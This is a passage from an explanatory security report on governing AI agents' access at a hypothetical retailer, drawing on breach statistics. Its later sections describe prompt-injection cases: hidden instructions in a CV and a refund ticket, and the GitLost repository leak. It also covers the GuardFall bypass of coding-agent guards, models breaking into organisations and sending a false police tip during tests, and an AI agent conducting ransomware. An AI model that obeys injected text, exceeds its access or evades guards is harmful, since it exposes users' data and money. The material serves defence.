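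However, the agencies admit that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents, and that the relevant standards and security tools are immature. The mismatch between governance and agents is easy to see at Merrow, though the agencies don't examine it in detail.

Merrow reviews its employees' access every three months. An agent can create sub-agents to handle parts of a task, and a sub-agent that exists for ten minutes could be created and deleted between two reviews. The agencies recommend keeping a registry of approved agents and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in it. This works better for short-lived agents than a periodic review because the check happens when the agent requests access.

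Companies also tend to give people more access than they need and rely on their judgement. A clerk at Merrow who can open the customer table is unlikely to email it to a stranger who asks for it, since she would find the request odd and could lose her job. Those restraints don't carry over to an agent that does the same work. NIST's identity specialists add that agents can try many routes to a goal, much faster than a person and with tools and data nobody expected them to use. Giving the agent the clerk's permissions would therefore be riskier than giving them to the clerk.

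Approval rules have a similar problem, because an agent can ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests. NIST's specialists compare this to an attack in which criminals send someone sign-in notifications until the person gives up and accepts one.

Merrow can still use its existing framework to decide who is responsible for access, how to test it and what to do after a breach, so none of this is a good argument for a separate discipline. It does have to change some of the framework's rules so that credentials expire sooner, every request is checked, and approval is required for fewer, more important actions.

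### Do frameworks favour what is easy to check?

Auditability could also bias control frameworks. Auditors need requirements they can mark as met or unmet, so a framework may give too much space to those and too little to dangers that are harder to measure.

Logging is the clearest example, because an auditor can confirm in a few minutes that it is on. But Anthropic had logs of its model's false police tip and still took 72 days to notice it. SP 800-53 has a separate control for reviewing records, but an auditor may accept a signed form as evidence, and the form doesn't show whether the reviewer understood the logs.

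OWASP's ranking of misinformation may be another example. Infosecurity Magazine reports that misinformation is one of the top threats by number of incidents, but it is only seventh on OWASP's list. No permission setting can stop the staff assistant from telling Dana the wrong notice period for the kettle contract. But OWASP may simply think that most false answers do less damage than a stolen database, so the ranking is weak evidence of bias.

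Starting from an existing catalogue can also bring in controls that have little to do with AI. The additional controls that NIST proposed for predictive AI include automatic voltage controls and alarms for environmental conditions, which are sensible in any server room. NIST described the list as incomplete and asked for comments, so the final version may drop these two.

The frameworks also cover risks that are hard to check, so ease of checking can't be the only reason for what they include. OWASP put prompt injection first even though the incident count didn't support that ranking and no test can certify that a model is safe from it. The six agencies recommend watching for changes in an agent's goals and for differences between its stated intentions and its behaviour, both of which are very hard to audit.

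Ease of checking is also a real merit in a control. If Merrow can't tell whether a safeguard is working, it may not discover that someone has turned it off. But an audit can go wrong when the auditor checks something easier than the outcome that matters. A written policy of least privilege is easy to find, but the auditor can learn almost nothing from it about what the support agent's credential allows. The auditor can test that directly by using the credential to try to export the customer table, which takes a little longer.

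Even good tests of single controls can miss dangers that arise when tools are combined, as when the support agent can both read customer records and send email. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners consider it insufficient to analyse an agent's components separately. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, which starts with a loss the organisation wants to avoid and works back to the actions and interactions that could cause it. Merrow's engineers would start with "a stranger obtains customer records" and look for every way that could happen, including through the two tools together. This takes more time and skill than a checklist, and two teams could reach different answers, so an auditor would find it harder to mark as passed or failed.

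## Why do the failures persist, and what risk remains when they are fixed?

Merrow could have prevented all four failures with controls that engineers used long before companies deployed language models. The frameworks that recommend those controls are easy to find, but excess access is still normal, as it was before companies ran agents.

### Excess access before AI

Parkinson and colleagues cite two measurements of excess permissions in systems other than AI agents. A 2023 Microsoft report on cloud services found that identities (the accounts of people and programs) used only 1% of the permissions they held. A 2022 study by Koishybayev and colleagues found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the automated jobs that test and publish code, had more privileges than they needed.

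Some unused permissions are necessary. Merrow's engineers may go years without restoring a backup and still need permission to do it. But emergencies are unlikely to explain most of the other 99%. The GitHub figure is even harder to excuse, because a workflow does much the same job each time, so its needs are easier to predict than an agent's.

Parkinson and colleagues suggest that excess access persists because most people who have it never use it, so nobody has a reason to remove it. An agent that inherits the same access may use it.

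The usual alternative is just-in-time access, which grants a privilege when a task needs it and withdraws it afterwards, as Merrow does with Tom's ten-minute token. CyberArk (2026), a security company that sells such products, surveyed 500 American practitioners and found that 91% had at least half of their privileged access permanently switched on. Only 1% had fully implemented just-in-time access, although 76% said their strategy for managing privileged access was ready for AI, cloud and hybrid systems. The 91% figure is more informative than the 1%, because a company that uses just-in-time access only for its most dangerous accounts would not count as having fully implemented it.

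### Ownership, defaults and old permissions

Several teams built Merrow's support agent. The data team chose the model, a developer supplied the credential, and the payments team ran the refund service. The security team heard about the agent a week before launch. Each team could reasonably assume that another had checked what the credential allowed.

A lack of coordination between governance and security teams seems to be common. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that only 19% of the organisations in IBM's study, all of which had suffered data breaches, had such coordination. Only 46% secured the service accounts, keys and other non-human identities in their AI workflows.

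An agent can also lose its owner. If Merrow's developer resigned and the IT department closed her account, her administrator key would stop working and so would the agent. Teams can avoid this by moving the agent to a shared service account, but that account remains after everyone who knew why it needed each permission has left. An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly recommends looking for credentials that never expire and agents whose original owner has moved on.

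Vendors' defaults add to the problem. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) notes that many protections against intruders already exist, but organisations often have to turn them on because vendors also want their software to be easy to use from the start. A developer trying several vector stores will probably keep the first one that works, so a vendor that requires a password may lose customers. *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026) covers more than 1,200 organisations that the security company Orca monitors. Among those using SageMaker, Amazon's service for building and running models, 80% had all five insecure defaults that Orca checks, including direct internet access and full administrative control of the machine. A vendor can fix this for new customers by changing its defaults, as MongoDB's makers did.

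Some tools also pass on a developer's access automatically. O'Reilly describes a flaw that the security company Wiz found in Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. The assistant loaded MCP configuration files from any project a developer opened, and in some setups opening the wrong project was enough to give an agent all of the developer's access to AWS.

Removing excess permissions from an account is risky for whoever does it. Suppose Merrow's shared service account holds 60 permissions, and three months of logs show that its programs used nine. An engineer could remove the other 51, but the stock count that runs every January might need one of them. If the count fails, everyone will know her change caused it, whereas leaving the permissions alone will probably cause no trouble this year. To remove them safely, she has to ask every team that might use the account, and some tasks have no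 single smallest set of permissions for her to aim for.

This work can be slow. In Verizon's data on cloud accounts at companies' outside suppliers, the suppliers resolved half of the problems with multi-factor login within a month, but took almost eight months to resolve half of the weak passwords and misconfigured permissions. Removing old permissions also competes with more urgent work, such as patching known flaws, which come with a patch and often a deadline that unneeded permissions usually lack. In 2025, the median organisation had to patch 16 flaws from the US government's list of those known to be exploited by attackers, up from 11 the year before. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of such flaws, down from 38%.

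Some managers give agents standing access because they think they have no choice. O'Reilly cites a survey by Delinea, which sells access-management software, in which 74% of organisations said that agents and other non-human identities need standing access to keep services running, and 59% said they lacked a viable alternative. An alternative does exist for predictable work like Merrow's refunds, but it makes them depend on the authorisation server that issues the ten-minute tokens. If that server goes down, refunds stop, whereas the old administrator key would have kept working.

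Pressure to move quickly is another reason. *Enterprises still aren't getting IAM right* reports that 63% of the people CyberArk surveyed said employees bypass security controls to work faster. Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on their work devices, up from 15% a year earlier. The full report includes authorised use in that 45%, but O'Reilly and Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), present it as use of unapproved tools. Either way, the share tripled in a year, and few security teams can have grown that fast.

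### What the breach statistics count

Two large annual studies give partial evidence of how much of the harm from AI systems comes from these failures. IBM (2026) examines what breaches cost, and Verizon examines how they happen.

| | IBM | Verizon |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 602 organisations that had a breach | More than 31,000 security incidents, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches |
| Period | March 2025 to February 2026 | November 2024 to October 2025 |
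| Who gathered the data | The Ponemon Institute, with IBM as sponsor and analyst | Verizon and almost 100 contributors, including investigators, police and insurers |
| Key definition | An AI-related breach is an attack on AI models or applications | A breach is the confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party |
| Main limitation | It includes no organisations that avoided a breach | North America is over-represented, as Computer Weekly notes |

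In IBM's sample, 21% of organisations reported an AI-related breach, up from 13% a year earlier. The two most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations affecting AI workloads (27%). If no breach had both causes, the two account for 54% of AI-related breaches. That supports IBM's view that the weak points are mostly in the systems around the model. The 54% can't all be attributed to Merrow's four failures, because someone can compromise an application through an unpatched flaw or a stolen password even when its permissions are correct.

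IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) adds that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. In the whole sample, 40% used access controls on their AI models and data. If both figures describe the same controls, a rough comparison is possible:

- About 126 organisations had an AI-related breach, and about 10 of them had the controls.
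- About 241 organisations in the sample had the controls, so about 4% of those with controls had an AI-related breach.
- The other 361 organisations had about 116 such breaches, or 32%.

Access controls probably don't explain all of the eightfold difference. An organisation that has just had a breach is likely to decide that its controls weren't "proper". Organisations that control access to AI may also be more careful in other ways.

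The cost figures are less helpful. *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026) reports an average cost of $5.33 million for incidents involving AI and $4.70 million for the rest. The overall average of $4.99 million implies that about 46% of the sample is in the AI group. That is more than twice the share that reported an attack on AI, so the group may include other incidents, such as employees putting company data into unapproved chatbots.

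Verizon covers similar failures in its main categories but doesn't separate AI systems from other software. It defines a misconfiguration error as putting a data store on the internet without appropriate access controls, which fits Merrow's open vector store. Errors of all kinds caused nearly 9% of breaches, and misconfiguration was among the three most common. By comparison, 31% of breaches in which an intruder broke in began with a software flaw.

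Excess access seldom starts a breach but matters more once an intruder is inside, so a count of first causes understates its importance. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* cites Verizon's finding that 83% of privilege-escalation incidents, in which an intruder gains more access, did not involve exploiting a software flaw. CIS attributes this to misconfigurations, excessive permissions and misused credentials. Verizon also reports that in 16% of the organisations it had data on, an intruder who controlled an ordinary account had about an 80% chance of reaching a key administrator account or system.

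The definition of a breach also excludes some of these failures. Merrow's open vector store wouldn't count, because without logs nobody can confirm a disclosure, and Dana had no reason to report seeing Leo's salary review. Ordinary weaknesses probably contribute to a large share of known breaches of AI systems, but neither study gives a reliable percentage.

### Attacks that use AI

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the AI-assisted attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. That judgment covers people who use AI to attack computer systems in general, so Merrow can't use it to work out what share of attacks on its agents the same practices would stop.

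Attackers' use of AI gives Merrow a reason to hurry. An earlier NCSC forecast said that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, which would mean more attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. Automated searches would presumably also find open vector stores sooner.

Researchers at the security company Sysdig documented a 2026 attack that they believe was the first ransomware operation an AI agent carried out from end to end, O'Reilly reports. The agent got in through a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. Langflow's developers had patched the flaw in April 2025, but the victim had still not installed the patch in June 2026. The agent collected keys for several AI and cloud services, used default credentials to enter a storage system, then encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted the originals. When one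 login attempt failed, it found a workaround in 31 seconds.

A person had set up the operation and supplied administrator credentials from an earlier breach. The agent's speed was new, but O'Reilly describes long-standing weaknesses, the first of which the victim could have fixed more than a year earlier.

### The case that the main danger lies elsewhere

These controls may still miss the most serious risk. Suppose Priya asks an assistant to read job applicants' CVs, compare their experience with Merrow's pay bands and email each one an offer. She is entitled to read the CVs and the salary files and to send the emails. One CV contains a hidden instruction to include the current team's salaries in the reply. The assistant follows it, and every permission check succeeds because Priya has access.

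O'Reilly describes a demonstration called GitLost, in which the security company Noma planted instructions in a public GitHub issue. An agent that could read several repositories then copied the contents of a private one into a public comment. Narrower access would have prevented this, but useful agents often need broad access. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant with a common type of GitHub token, which lets it use about 40 tools in every repository its user can reach. To summarise one repository's open issues, it needs only two of those tools and no write access. But its next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires changing code, and the one after that may involve a different repository.

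An organisation can forbid the dangerous combination of untrusted text, private data and a way to send information out, but some legitimate work needs all three. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their version of this rule would stop an agent from moving private code to a public repository unless the owner approved an exception. The same rule would stop Priya's assistant from sending the offers.

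Capable agents can also get around restrictions. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests, and one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police without needing any special access. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face added to concern about what capable agents can do outside their intended limits. O'Reilly also describes GuardFall, a technique that got past the safety guards on 10 of 11 open-source coding agents. The guards checked the text of each command, but the program that ran the command rewrote that text before running it, so a command that looked harmless could do something else.

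IBM's figures also partly support the sceptic. The attacks on AI that were most expensive on average were model inversion ($6.07 million), in which an attacker reconstructs sensitive training data from a model's answers, and prompt injection ($5.89 million). As companies fix the ordinary failures, attackers will have more reason to use these methods. A company that has completed its checklist may also feel safe enough to give its agents more important work.

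The objection is strongest for general assistants and coding agents, whose everyday work can require all three parts of the dangerous combination. The ordinary controls are still just as valuable, because an injected instruction gives an attacker only the access that the agent has or can obtain. GuardFall rewrote bad commands to get past guards that tried to recognise them, but rewriting a command doesn't add permissions to the agent's credential.

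### A false refund with every control in place

Suppose Merrow has applied all the controls it chose for its support agent. Max, a customer, buys a £180 blender, which arrives in perfect condition. He writes a ticket saying that it is broken and hides an instruction in the ticket telling the agent that a Merrow engineer has already inspected the blender.

The agent's token covers only Max's orders, and the £180 refund meets every refund rule without needing an employee's approval. The payment goes through, and the log records every step correctly. Max gets his money back and keeps the blender because the refund service has no way to check whether it is broken.

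Max may need several attempts. Assume that the model follows 3% of such instructions, which is close to the average that He, Wang and colleagues achieved against adaptive attacks. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 messages works is:

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The controls hardly change that probability, but they greatly change what Max can gain:

| | With the old administrator key | With every control in place |
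|---|---|---|
| Customer records he could obtain | The whole customer table | None but his own |
| Refunds he could obtain | Refunds on any order | One refund of £180 |
| What the investigator could find | A payment from a shared account | The ticket, the hidden instruction and the refund |

Further messages about the same blender gain him nothing, because the rules allow only one refund per order. He could buy more blenders, but the pause after the fifth refund to one address would stop him at £900, 84% less than Merrow lost in the earlier run of 31 refunds.

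Someone with ten delivery addresses could still collect £9,000 under that limit. Merrow could also pause all automatic refunds once they reach £3,000 in a day. This would cap the day's loss however many addresses someone used, but it would delay refunds for more of its honest customers.

A human clerk might also have believed Max, and retailers already expect to lose some money to false claims. The agent can make similar mistakes much faster, so the daily limit matters more than it would for a clerk.

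A single email from Priya's assistant could reveal the whole team's pay, and Merrow couldn't take it back, so the harm isn't comparable to a £180 loss. Priya can let the assistant draft the offers, but she should read each one and send it herself.
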